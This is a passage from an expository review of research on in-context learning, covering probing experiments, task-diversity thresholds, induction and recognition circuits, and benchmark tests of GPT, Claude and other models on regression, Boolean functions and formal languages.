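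As a control, the researchers trained another transformer on a single linear function whose weights were all 1, so it didn't need to learn the function from its prompt. Probes recovered the two quantities much less well from this model. The main model's activations therefore contained information that doesn't arise just from processing pairs of numbers.

The probes can't distinguish gradient descent from ridge regression, because both use Xᵀy. The least-squares weights are not specific to either method, and after four noiseless exemplars they equal the true weights. A better test would be to probe for the matrix inverse in the ridge solution, or for the intermediate weights after each gradient step.

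A probe with a hidden layer recovered the quantities better than a linear one, so the transformer did not store them as directly as in the theoretical constructions, and the probe had to do some computation to extract them. The experiment also doesn't show that the transformer used the weights to answer. Testing that would require altering the encoded weights and checking whether the predictions changed to match.

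### How many training tasks are enough

Akyürek and colleagues gave their models a new random function in every training prompt, so memorising functions was never a good strategy. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, made memorising possible by drawing all the training functions from a fixed list. They varied the list's length, M, and tested each transformer on functions from the list and on new ones. The functions were linear, with eight features and noisy outputs, and each prompt contained up to 16 input-output pairs.

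In this set-up, the ideal predictor for the training prompts is known exactly. It averages the M weight vectors on the list, giving vector wᵢ a share of the total in proportion to

exp( −(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² )

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Vectors that fit the exemplars badly get almost no share. For new functions, the ideal predictor is ridge regression with a penalty of σ². The researchers could therefore measure whether each transformer behaved more like a learner choosing among memorised functions or like one estimating the weights afresh.

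With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer matched the memorising predictor. It was nearly optimal on those functions and poor on new ones. With more training functions, it moved towards ridge regression. The memorising predictor also gets closer to ridge regression as the training functions fill the space of possible functions, but much more slowly than the transformer did.

The threshold appeared when Raventós and colleagues gave the models more training prompts without adding functions. The extra training made predictions less like ridge regression when the list had 1,024 to 16,384 functions, and more like it when the list had 32,768 or more. This is surprising because the memorising predictor always has the lowest training loss on a finite list. Above the threshold, the transformers learned a method that had slightly higher training loss but worked on functions that were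 not in the list.

If the list is taken as the set of possible concepts, Xie and colleagues' Bayesian theory describes the models well below the threshold but fails above it. Raventós and colleagues therefore call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian". The term can be misleading, because ridge regression is itself the Bayesian answer for the wider distribution from which the list came.

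One possible explanation is that the transformer had memorised a long list of weight vectors only approximately. To test this, the researchers replaced each vector on the list with a cloud of nearby ones, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new functions. The transformer still did better than the resulting predictor. Another possibility is that the models hadn't trained long enough to memorise the list. The researchers trained a smaller model, with a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 functions, for four times as long, and the threshold didn't move. They acknowledge that even this training was finite.

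The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of features doubled, from about 16,000 functions with 8 features to about 65,000 with 32. The number of functions needed to cover the whole space would grow exponentially, so the transformers can't have relied on the list containing a close match for every new function.

A model trained on fewer functions than the threshold can still do fairly well on new functions. With 1,024 training functions, Raventós and colleagues' transformer beat the memorising predictor on functions midway between two training functions, though it did worse than ridge regression. This helps explain why 10,000 functions were nearly enough for Garg and colleagues' model. Below the threshold, but not above it, further training makes a model more like the memorising predictor, so a model below the threshold can be accurate if training ends before that happens.

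### Circuits for recognising and for learning

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced a similar transition to particular circuits. Their task was simpler than regression and used sequences of symbols generated by Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K fixed chains, each with 10 symbols, and also tested them on new chains.

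Suppose a sequence begins A B A B A C A B A. A network could predict the next symbol in four ways.

| Strategy | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Count symbols | A, which makes up 5 of the 9 symbols |
| Count pairs | B, which followed A three times out of four |
| Recognise the chain from its symbol counts | The stored probabilities after A for the training chain that fits best |
| Recognise the chain from its pair counts | The same, with a more reliable choice of chain |

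All the networks started by counting symbols. With few training chains, they then recognised the training chains, first from symbol counts and later from pair counts. With many chains, they switched abruptly to counting pairs, which also works on chains outside the training set. With an intermediate number of chains, they counted pairs for a while and later returned to recognising the training chains.

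Gibson and colleagues found the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences. To count pairs, the first attention layer copies each symbol into the position after it. The second layer then finds the positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages the symbols there. This circuit is called an induction head, and researchers had already found them in language models.

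The recognition circuit also starts by forming pairs, but its second attention layer averages an encoding of all the pairs into a single vector, which identifies the chain. The network's last block combines this vector with the current symbol and produces the stored probabilities. To test this account, the researchers took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the network uses the vector to make its predictions.

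The networks first learned to count pairs when there were more than about 94 training chains. Gibson and colleagues explain this boundary as a race between the pair-counting and memorisation circuits, in which the one that becomes useful first reduces the pressure on the other to develop. Slowing the learning of the pair-counting circuit roughly doubled the boundary, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain it was processing raised it about tenfold. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. With 94 chains, some seeds produced pair counting early in training, while others had not produced it after 50,000 steps.

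A second boundary, at about 7,000 chains, separates networks that eventually return to memorising from those that never do. The researchers estimated it by extrapolating how long the return took, though another extrapolation gave about 5,000. In a simplified model of the recognition circuit, the main limit was how many chains' probabilities the last block could retrieve from the vector. Nguyen and Nallamala (2025), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had attributed the transition more to learning speed than to limited capacity. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower boundary to learning speed and the upper one to capacity.

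The regression results look much the same. Below their threshold, Raventós and colleagues' smaller transformers first approached ridge regression during training and then moved away from it. Larger transformers had a higher threshold, as we would expect if memory were the limit. But Gibson and colleagues traced circuits only for Markov chains. The circuit that counts pairs of symbols can't estimate the weights of a linear function, so the explanation applies to regression only by analogy.

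The two circuits also don't correspond exactly to recognition and learning. In the simplified model, the recognition circuit could learn new chains if training was varied enough and the vector had room for about 100 numbers, the size of a full table of pair probabilities. The vector then held the pair statistics themselves, and the last block read them directly. So researchers who find that a language model summarises its exemplars in a single vector still need to check what the vector contains before calling the process recognition.

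### Classification as a likelihood-ratio test

For classification, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, compared a transformer with the best possible decision rule. If the distribution of inputs in each class is known, this rule is a likelihood-ratio test. It computes

Λ(q) = log [ p(q | class 1) / p(q | class 0) ]

and answers class 1 if Λ(q) is above a threshold, which is zero when the classes are equally common. A result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma says that no other test with the same rate of false alarms detects more members of class 1.

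The researchers trained two-layer transformers on two kinds of task, each with 16 features and 32 exemplars. In the first, the classes are round clouds of equal spread centred at k + μ and k − μ. The direction μ and the shift k change from prompt to prompt, and Λ(q) = 2μ·(q − k), which gives a straight boundary. In the second, both clouds are centred at zero but differ in spread, so Λ depends only on the squared length of the query and the boundary is a sphere.

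| | Shifted clouds | Clouds of different spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer's accuracy | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy of the test with the true parameters | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| Correlation between the transformer's score and Λ | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The 0.60 understates how closely the transformer matched Λ for clouds of different spread. The transformer ranked queries in almost the same order as Λ (rank correlation 0.98), but its scores levelled off for extreme queries, which doesn't affect the class it chooses.

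Chaudhry and Gadkari take the 6-point gap for the shifted clouds as a sign that the transformer only approximates the test. However, the test in the table uses the true values of μ and k, which no learner could work out from 32 exemplars. A learner that estimates each cloud's centre by averaging about 16 exemplars would be about 79% accurate, and its scores would correlate with Λ at about 0.88. The transformer was almost as good. For clouds of different spread, a learner has only two numbers to estimate, and each exemplar provides 16 measurements of one of them, so 32 exemplars are nearly as good as knowing the true values.

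The transformer's accuracy fell to 64.7% when the shifts were three times as large as in training, whereas a learner that averages the exemplars would have been unaffected. Like Garg and colleagues' models, the transformer had learned a method that was close to ideal only on inputs like those in its training.

Chaudhry and Gadkari also tested whether the transformer was just matching the query to similar exemplars. They compared its scores with an average of the exemplars' labels, weighting exemplar i in proportion to exp(q·xᵢ). The correlation was only about 0.33. This rules out only one weak similarity rule. In the shifted task, k is typically about 12 units long while μ has length 1, so q·xᵢ depends mostly on where the pair of clouds is and little on which cloud a point belongs to. A rule that first subtracted the average input would have been a fairer comparison.

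The task in which the clouds have different spreads gives better evidence. On average, a query from the wider cloud is closer to exemplars of the narrower cloud than to those of its own. A rule that picks the class with the smaller average distance would therefore nearly always pick the narrower cloud and score about 50%, far below the transformer's 83%.

The transformer may still be using a more flexible kind of similarity matching. When the researchers kept the matrices that attention uses to compare positions at their random starting values, accuracy on the shifted clouds fell to chance. The transformer evidently needs to learn how to compare inputs, but this is equally consistent with a similarity rule that uses a learned measure and with the estimation of class centres. Shuffling the labels also reduced accuracy to chance, so the model was using the pairings of inputs and labels, not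 just finding clusters.

Chaudhry and Gadkari used the logit lens, which applies the transformer's output step to its intermediate activations. For the shifted clouds, the result already correlated with Λ partway through the network. For the different spreads, it showed almost no correlation until the final output. They suggest that attention heads in the first layer contribute directly to the answer in the linear task but compute intermediate quantities, such as squared lengths, in the other. The early layers may have contained more information than the logit lens detected, because it can miss information stored in a form the output step can't read. They describe their evidence as correlational, since they did not alter the activations to test their account.

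### Hidden classifiers made from a model's own activations

These studies all used transformers trained for the task. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) instead studied eight pretrained language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The inputs were ordinary sentences, mainly short statements about moral situations, but the labels came from hidden classifiers defined on the model's own activations.

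To make a classifier, the researchers choose a layer and an axis, meaning a direction in the space of that layer's activations. They run each sentence through the model and average the layer's activations over its words to get a vector h. With w as the axis, the label is

1 if w·h > 0, otherwise 0

The classifier is linear and has thousands of features, which are activations, but the model receives only the sentences and labels. Each sentence in the prompt ends with its label, presented as a "score". A prompt contains 500 sentences, and the researchers record the model's prediction of every score. They also run each prompt with all the labels swapped, to cancel any preference for 0 or 1.

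Most of the axes Xiong and colleagues used were principal components, specifically components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. The first principal component is the direction in which the sentences' activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all earlier ones. For comparison, they added the axis that best separated the dataset's original labels, such as moral and immoral.

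Whether a model could learn a classifier depended on how much the model's activations varied along the classifier's axis. Accuracy rose quickly with more exemplars for the original-label axis and for components 1 to 8. It was much lower and rose more slowly for components 32, 128 and 512. The pattern was similar at all five layers the researchers tried, and for one Qwen model on five datasets.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not a general-purpose algorithm, because it depends on the structure a model acquired in training. But many general algorithms would show the same pattern. For example, a learner could average the activations in each class and assign the query to the nearer average. Along an axis with little variation, the two averages are close together, and chance differences in other directions can easily hide the gap. By a rough calculation, learning an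 axis with a tenth of the variance takes about 100 times as many exemplars. Such a learner would fail on the later components within 500 sentences, even though it can in principle learn any axis.

Task recognition could also explain part of the pattern. The leading components capture the largest differences between the model's activations for different sentences, and some may correspond to familiar properties such as topic or tone. The model might then only need to identify which property determines the labels. The later components are less likely to correspond to familiar properties, so success on them would have been better evidence that the model had learned a new rule.

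For the classifiers that models learned well, the final-layer activations for the two classes also became more compact and easier to separate with a flat boundary as exemplars accumulated. A measure of this separability had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy across models, axes and numbers of exemplars, but only 0.52 in the tests of one model on five datasets. The correlation doesn't show whether the separation produces the correct answers or is a by-product of the same process.

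To identify the learning rule, the researchers fitted six simple learners to the final-layer activations and measured how well each predicted the language model's answers. The prototype learner, which stores only the average of each class and chooses the nearer one, predicted them best. It did better than nearest neighbour, which compares the query with every stored exemplar, and than gradient descent on one exemplar at a time. Some of the other learners classified the sentences more accurately from the same activations than the language model did, so the model was not using all the information in them.

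This is evidence that the language models combine exemplars instead of copying from the closest one, but it doesn't rule out gradient descent. Comparing a query with class averages can be equivalent to taking one gradient step on all the exemplars at once, as in Frei and Vardi's model. Xiong and colleagues' gradient-descent learner made many small updates in sequence, so its poorer fit is evidence against only that version. The prototype learner works on activations that the language model has already changed in response to the exemplars. Much of the learning may happen during that change, and the comparison doesn't show which algorithm does it.

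## Accuracy tests of pretrained language models

Researchers can inspect a model's activations only if they have its weights, and the companies that make the strongest language models keep the weights private. Most of the evidence about those models therefore comes from the accuracy of their answers.

### Early trials with GPT-3

An informal trial in 2022 tested GPT-3 models on small tables of whole numbers. One was the iris data, with the measurements rescaled and rounded so that a model couldn't just continue a memorised file. With 75 examples, four models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters labelled 90% to 96% of the other flowers correctly. Logistic regression and a vote among the five nearest neighbours both scored 96%. Iris is an easy dataset, though, and a model might recognise it even after these changes.

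The trial also used nine invented patterns of points in two dimensions, with 50 examples each. The models' average accuracy was 72% to 76%, compared with 82% for a five-nearest-neighbours classifier and 62% for logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries. On a pattern where each class filled two opposite corners of a square, logistic regression scored 48% and the largest model 70%, so GPT-3 was not limited to straight boundaries. The largest model beat the smallest by only 2 percentage points on average, which could easily be due to chance.

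Replacing every digit with a random letter lowered the largest model's average accuracy from 76% to 59%, or to 62% with spaces between the letters. A method that treated digits as arbitrary symbols should have lost little, so the model was probably using some knowledge of numerical size. In regression, it extended a noisy straight line beyond the range of its 15 examples, which a nearest-neighbour method can't do. It extended one parabola well but another badly.

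### A linear classifier in 16 dimensions

The 2023 paper *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* reports a test in which random linear classifiers labeled lists of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as Foo or Bar. In 16 dimensions, with 16 exemplars per class, the largest Codex model scored 19 percentage points above random guessing, while the smaller ones scored at most 9 points above it.

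Each accuracy p comes from only 100 queries, so its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/100), is about 5 points. The table gives the range of plausible true accuracies for each result.

| Result | Measured | Rough 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest Codex model | 69% | 60% to 78% |
| Smaller Codex models, at most | 59% | 49% to 69% |
| Difference between them | 10 points | −3 to 23 points |

The largest model therefore did better than chance. The smaller ones may have done no better than chance, or nearly as well as the largest. If all the models answered the same queries, comparing them query by query could narrow the last range. The test is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the ability appears with scale. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the Codex models, so the researchers assumed that the order of the model names matched the order of their sizes.

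Random guessing is also too weak a baseline for this test, since always predicting the more common class would have scored 75% on average. The largest model learned something from its exemplars, but it could have done so without learning any of the classifier's weights.

### Boolean functions that transformers can and cannot learn

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, tested purpose-trained transformers and language models on the same kinds of task, using functions of bits. These functions avoid some of the difficulties of writing numbers as text, and learning theorists know how many examples it takes to learn many of them.

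A conjunction outputs 1 only if every condition on a hidden list holds, for example that bit 2 is 1, bit 6 is 0 and bit 7 is 1. A 3-DNF outputs 1 if at least one of three conjunctions does. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1. The researchers trained a separate transformer for each class, drawing a new function for every prompt. The table gives percentage accuracy on the last input of each prompt, averaged over 1,280 prompts.

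| Hidden function | Bits | Inputs in prompt | Nearest neighbour | Network fitted to the exemplars | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conjunction | 28 | 70 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| 3-DNF | 28 | 100 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| Majority vote of bits | 28 | 100 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| Linear classifier with whole-number weights | 20 | 70 | 70.0 | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| Parity of 2 bits | 10 | 140 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 53.7 |
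| Parity of 3 bits | 20 | 140 | 55.3 | 50.2 | 49.1 |
| Parity of any subset | 20 | 140 | 49.2 | 50.6 | 50.6 |

The transformers learned conjunctions perfectly and did well on most other classes, but they failed on parities. A shortage of exemplars can't explain this failure. Each exemplar gives one equation, modulo 2, about which bits the parity depends on. Twenty independent equations are enough to determine which of the 20 bits those are, and the prompts had 139 exemplars.

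A lack of capacity also can't explain the failure on two bits out of ten. In another task with 10-bit inputs, a transformer learned to reproduce the nearest-neighbour rule with 100% accuracy. That rule would have scored 81.7% on the parity task, but training didn't find it. Parities give gradient descent very little signal because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that has most of the subset right scores no better than a random one.

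*What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) reports that the second version of TabPFN predicted the parity of all 10 bits with over 99% accuracy from 127 exemplars. This is easier than predicting the parity of a hidden subset of the bits, because the learner doesn't have to find the subset and the answer depends only on how many of the bits are 1.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained networks without attention on the same tasks. An LSTM and a newer design called Hyena matched the transformer on conjunctions and came close on most other classes. They did worse at imitating nearest neighbour, where the LSTM reached 79% accuracy and Hyena 86%, compared with the transformer's 100%. Models can therefore learn simple rules in context without attention, although most of the theory concerns it. Attention does seem to help a model find a particular example.

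### Teaching sequences

Most studies draw exemplars at random, but a teacher could choose more informative ones. A teaching sequence is a set of exemplars that only one function in the class fits. For a conjunction with k conditions, k + 2 exemplars are enough, so the three-condition example above needs only five. Two exemplars have the label 1 and differ in every bit that doesn't affect the label, so the conditions must concern the bits they share. Each of the other k exemplars has the label 0 and breaks only one condition, which shows that the condition is necessary.

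Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on prompts that began with the shortest teaching sequence. The models then reached perfect accuracy on all five classes tested, including parities of a few bits. Teaching sequences make parities easier because they can consist of inputs with a single 1, each marking one bit in the subset. The model can then identify the subset directly instead of solving equations.

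The experiment also showed that transformers can learn different algorithms for the same function class, depending on their training prompts. A transformer trained on random exemplars of conjunctions worked on prompts with a teaching sequence, but it needed more exemplars than the sequence contained. One trained only with teaching sequences did badly without them. A third, trained on an equal mix, was close to the best possible on both kinds of prompt. It behaved as if it chose between algorithms, which Bai and colleagues had proved a single transformer could do.

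### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested how much of this ability comes from training on text by freezing the weights of GPT-2 and training only new input and output layers around it. On conjunctions, this system was somewhat more accurate than nearest neighbour but much less accurate than a fully trained transformer. It imitated the nearest-neighbour rule almost perfectly. Some of GPT-2's attention heads focused on the label of the closest earlier input, much as induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the same symbol. A network of the same design with random frozen weights hardly beat chance.

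GPT-2 had therefore learned something useful from text, most likely the ability to find a match and copy what follows it. But the trained input layer could learn to give similar inputs similar vectors, which is part of the nearest-neighbour method, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 could do the same with bits typed into a prompt.

A direct test used LLaMA-2-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Each prompt contained an instruction to act as a learning algorithm, followed by strings of bits with their labels. The labels came from a hidden function, either a conjunction or a majority vote, and each accuracy figure came from 100 functions. All three models did at least as well as nearest neighbour on strings of up to 7 bits, and GPT-4 was slightly ahead of it even at 15 bits. At 80% accuracy, 100 functions give a standard error of 4 points, so a slight lead at any one prompt length could be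 due to chance.

With 7 bits there are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs. A Boolean function can give either label to each of them, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. No training text could list more than a tiny fraction of these. After 30 different exemplars, 2⁹⁸ functions still fit, and exactly half of them give any new input the label 1. A learner that considered all functions equally likely would therefore do no better than chance on new inputs, so a model needs a bias toward some functions to succeed.

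The hidden functions came from classes much smaller than the full set of 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of 7 bits. In a conjunction, each bit can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent, so there are only 3⁷ = 2,187 conjunctions. Rules of this form are common in program code, so a model may favour them from the start. If it does, it has to learn only about 11 bits of information from the exemplars, instead of 128.

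GPT-4 appears to favour simple rules. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes an experiment in which a simple and a complex Boolean function both fitted all the examples. On a query where the two disagreed, GPT-4 tended to follow the simple one. When only the complex function fitted, GPT-4's answers agreed more with the complex one. Nearest neighbour does not favour simple rules, so GPT-4 was probably not just copying the label of the closest example.

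Matching nearest neighbour is also a modest achievement when there are so few possible inputs. If 7-bit inputs are drawn uniformly and repeats aren't removed, 50 examples will include the query about a third of the time, and copying its label is then always correct. With 28-bit inputs, which very rarely repeat, nearest neighbour scored 81% on conjunctions, while the transformer trained for the task scored 100%. A language model that only matches nearest neighbour may therefore be far from the best possible learner.

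### Regression with numbers in text

The strongest early results came from regression. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with standard methods at their default settings. Each prompt contained 50 examples, with numbers rounded to two decimal places and features named only "Feature 0", "Feature 1" and so on. The researchers repeated most comparisons 100 times with new data.

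On a linear function with three features, only one of which affected the output, Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression, 2.26 for GPT-4, 2.58 for gradient boosting (the method behind XGBoost) and 5.32 for a random forest. This is impressive for a model trained on text, although the function is easy to learn. Once a learner has found the relevant feature, it can divide any output by that feature to get the weight. Claude 3 Opus did less well when more features mattered, and both the random forest and gradient boosting beat it when three out of ten features were relevant.

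The table gives average ranks among about 50 methods, where 1 is best.

| Method | Linear functions | Friedman functions | New formulas | Random networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 22.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31.8 | 28.7 | 32.8 | 40.5 |
| Linear regression | 1.2 | 16.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 |
| Gradient boosting | 24.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
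| One nearest-neighbour method | 29.7 | 25.7 | 18.2 | 10.0 |
| One wide neural network | 6.3 | 27.7 | 24.4 | 1.0 |

The Friedman functions are three non-linear formulas that statisticians have used as benchmarks since 1991. Claude 3 Opus had the best average rank over all the non-linear tasks, but it did much worse on the two datasets from random networks, one with a single hidden layer and the other a transformer block. Linear regression outranked both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 on these two datasets, which suggests that the functions were fairly close to linear, as random networks often are. The language models' success on formulas evidently didn't extend to every smooth function.

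Vacareanu and colleagues also tested whether the models were simply using a good version of nearest neighbour by comparing them with 70 versions, which differed in the number of neighbours, distance measure and weighting. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 on every dataset in this comparison. On the random networks, however, some nearest-neighbour methods did better than Claude 3 Opus. Akata and colleagues later found that Qwen-3 models had much smaller errors than nearest neighbour on random smooth functions.

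For classification, *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compares GPT-4o-mini and two smaller open models with nearest neighbours and logistic regression on the same exemplars. Accuracy was similar in most cases, and the language models behaved more like nearest neighbours. These models were weaker and the tasks were different, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but they show that a conclusion about one language model's algorithm may not hold for another.

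### Could the regression results come from recall?

Scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, can generate the Friedman functions, so their formulas are common in training text. New random inputs don't solve this problem, because a model that knows a formula can apply it to any input. Vacareanu and colleagues gave several replies to this concern.

Claude 3 Opus also had the best average rank on five newly written formulas. Nafar and colleagues object that simple expressions can closely approximate some of these formulas, and they are partly right. The simplest formula is a rising line with waves added, and a straight line alone explains about 95% of its variation. But the open model DBRX beat every standard method on this formula, including linear regression, so it must have fitted some of the waves too.

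The second reply concerned Falcon 40B, which did better than gradient boosting and random forests on linear functions with one feature. Its developers have published its training data, so researchers could search it for the test functions, but the experiment measured only accuracy.

The researchers also told the models which Friedman function they were predicting. Knowing the name should help a model that has memorised the formula. GPT-4's average error on the first function was 2.82 with the name and 2.80 without it, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the errors varied so much that the test could have missed a moderate effect. On the second function, GPT-4's average error was 39 with the name and 33 without it, with standard deviations of about 65. The name would also not help a model that had already recognised the function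 from the numbers.

The random linear functions are better evidence of in-context learning because their weights were new each time. GPT-4 also kept improving as the number of exemplars rose to 500, which would be less likely if it had memorized the formula.

The models' explanations reveal little about how they reach their predictions. Vacareanu and colleagues usually asked only for the answer, but in some trials they let Claude 3 Opus explain itself. On the wavy line, it described fitting a straight line and predicted 40.69, while without an explanation it answered 30.91. The true value was 30.86. On a Friedman function, it wrote out a linear formula and gave the result as 436.60, close to the true 434.54, but the formula comes to about 3,616. The accurate answers therefore came from a different calculation than the one it described.

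### Formal languages and shifted test data

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) is a much larger study with a less favourable conclusion. It tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 on nine computer science tasks, with up to 100 examples in each prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. In most of the tasks, the model answers a yes-or-no question about a string of symbols, such as whether it contains an even number of zeros or whether its second half is the first half reversed. A random 5% of the labels were wrong, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score about 95%.

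The table gives accuracy in per cent on the five tasks that have a baseline. The averages are for the prompt style and number of exemplars that worked best across models. The baseline is the best of a decision tree, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

| Task | Best model | Average of the models | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even number of zeros | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| Contains the pattern abcabb | 96 | 94 | 87 |
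| Reversed string | 77 | 61 | 72 |
| Result of stack operations | 92 | 73 | 72 |
| Vending machine balance | 94 | 81 | 84 |

The baselines beat the average language model on three of the five tasks, but they beat the best language model only on the first. The baselines had a large advantage because they trained on 2,000 labelled strings, while the language models were given at most 100 in the prompt. However, most prompts also described the task in words, which gave the language models an advantage too.

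Accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 exemplars, far more than the handful in a typical prompt. Part of the improvement came from learning the answer format. With two exemplars and no instructions, the models averaged between 9% and 22% on several yes-or-no tasks, where random guessing would score about 50%, because answers in the wrong format counted as errors.

To test the models under distribution shift, de Wynter changed the probabilities in the program that generated the strings. The five test sets ranged from no change to a difference of 0.85 in those probabilities. From one test set to the next, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points with exemplars alone, or less than 2 points in all, and by 1.4 points when the prompt also showed the model how to reason step by step. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning lost the most accuracy, at 2.7 points from one test set to the next, or about 11 points over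 the whole range.

de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one, because the models rely on patterns in the exemplars that don't hold elsewhere. The standard behind this verdict is strict. It requires a learner to stay accurate whatever distribution the test inputs come from, whereas the usual definition in learning theory tests a learner on the distribution that supplied its exemplars. Nearly all the baselines also lost accuracy under the shift, so by this standard ordinary decision trees and neural networks aren't robust learners either.

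The study is also less informative about hidden functions than its size suggests, because each task has one fixed rule. A model can have learned in training how to count zeros or reverse a string, so it may only need to recognise the task. In one control experiment, every exemplar had a negative label, yet GPT-4o's average accuracy was at least as high as with the ordinary exemplars. Those prompts contained no contrast between the classes, so much of the accuracy probably came from the task descriptions and the model's prior training.

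### Tests of newer models

The four models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. *SEDRAS*, a framework presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers more recent systems. It generates artificial scenarios with a hidden rule, and the model either receives data or chooses what to observe. The model then writes a theory of the rule in ordinary language. It turns the theory into code in a separate conversation, and the framework compares the code's output with the true rule.

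On 600 scenarios, Gemini 3.0 Pro had the best overall score. GPT 5.2 was best on purely symbolic data, and Grok 4.1 coped best as the rules became more complex. When choosing which data to collect, all the models explored less efficiently than a program that chose at random. They could therefore learn from examples that they would not have chosen themselves. A written theory shows whether a model can state a rule, but a model can predict well without being able to state one, as Claude 3 Opus did on the wavy line.

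Language models can do much better when they write the rule as a program instead of predicting labels directly. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model labelled examples of a hidden rule and asked it to propose short programs. They ran each program on examples the model had not seen and kept the most accurate one. With 200 examples in total, this method often recovered the exact rule for several kinds of parity, pattern matching and testing whether a number is prime. Language models that predicted labels directly from the prompt did not reliably generalize to longer inputs, and neither did fine-tuned models or XGBoost.

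Singhal and colleagues explain the advantage by counting the candidate rules. There are about 10 billion parities of 10 bits out of 50. Identifying one takes about 33 bits of information, so a learner that could check every candidate would need only a few dozen exemplars. They prove that a common form of gradient descent needs a number of exemplars that grows with the square root of the number of candidates, and that square root is about 100,000 here. A language model that proposes plausible programs avoids both the long search and the weak gradients.

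This procedure relies heavily on the text and the external computer, so its success is weak evidence of what a model can learn inside its own calculations. Recall may also help. In the prime number task, the model tried rules about digits and remainders before it proposed the well-known Miller–Rabin test. It had recognised a famous property, which it couldn't do with a randomly chosen subset of bits.

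*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tests direct prediction on a smaller problem. The hidden function gives each whole number from 0 to 15 a different output. Some of these functions are involutions, which swap numbers in pairs, so if f(3) = 9, then f(9) = 3. In an unrestricted function with f(3) = 9, f(9) would be 3 only about one time in 15. A single confirmed swap is therefore strong evidence for an involution, and an ideal learner should expect more swaps after seeing one.

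The frontier models tested, including versions of Claude and Gemini, shifted their predictions in the right direction and became more certain as they saw more pairs. A small transformer trained on this exact task was much closer to the ideal. The paper notes that the comparison favours the small model because it was trained on the same distribution. The researchers could also read the small model's probabilities directly, but had to estimate those of Claude and Gemini from 20 sampled answers per query.

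### Trees and networks

Researchers have run few tests of pretrained language models on most of the function classes they use with purpose-trained transformers. The main results for random linear classifiers come from tests of Codex and from Garnelo and Czarnecki's 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6. For small neural networks, the main results come from Vacareanu and colleagues, who tested models from 2024 and earlier on two regression datasets. None of the studies described above gave a pretrained model examples whose class labels came from a random neural network.

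Random decision trees are the largest gap in these tests. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) includes both trees and ReLU networks, but its GPT-2-style model was trained from scratch on those tasks, like Garg and colleagues' model. The closest task to a decision tree in the tests of GPT-4 was a conjunction, which is a tree with only one branch leading to the label 1. A full four-level tree with two labels can have many such branches, so success on conjunctions is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 or its successors would do on full trees.

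## Maps of the decisions language models make

An accuracy score measures how often a model is right, but doesn't show where its errors are. If a hidden classifier has only two features, researchers can also map the model's decisions. They put exemplars in the prompt, add one point of a regular grid as the query and record the model's answer. They repeat this for every grid point, keeping the exemplars and their order the same, and colour each point by its predicted class. The model's decision boundary is where the colour changes.

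### What a map adds to an accuracy score

Two models with the same accuracy can have different maps. Suppose the true boundary runs horizontally through the middle of a 100 by 100 grid. One model draws a straight boundary tilted by 11 degrees, and another finds the right boundary but gives wrong answers at 500 isolated points. Both are right on 95% of the grid, but the first has learned a slightly wrong rule, while the second can change its answer after a tiny change in the input.

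Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, quantify this difference with a measure called smoothness. Smoothness is 1 minus the fraction of grid points whose predicted class differs from that of at least two of their four neighbours. The table gives the smoothness of some imaginary maps.

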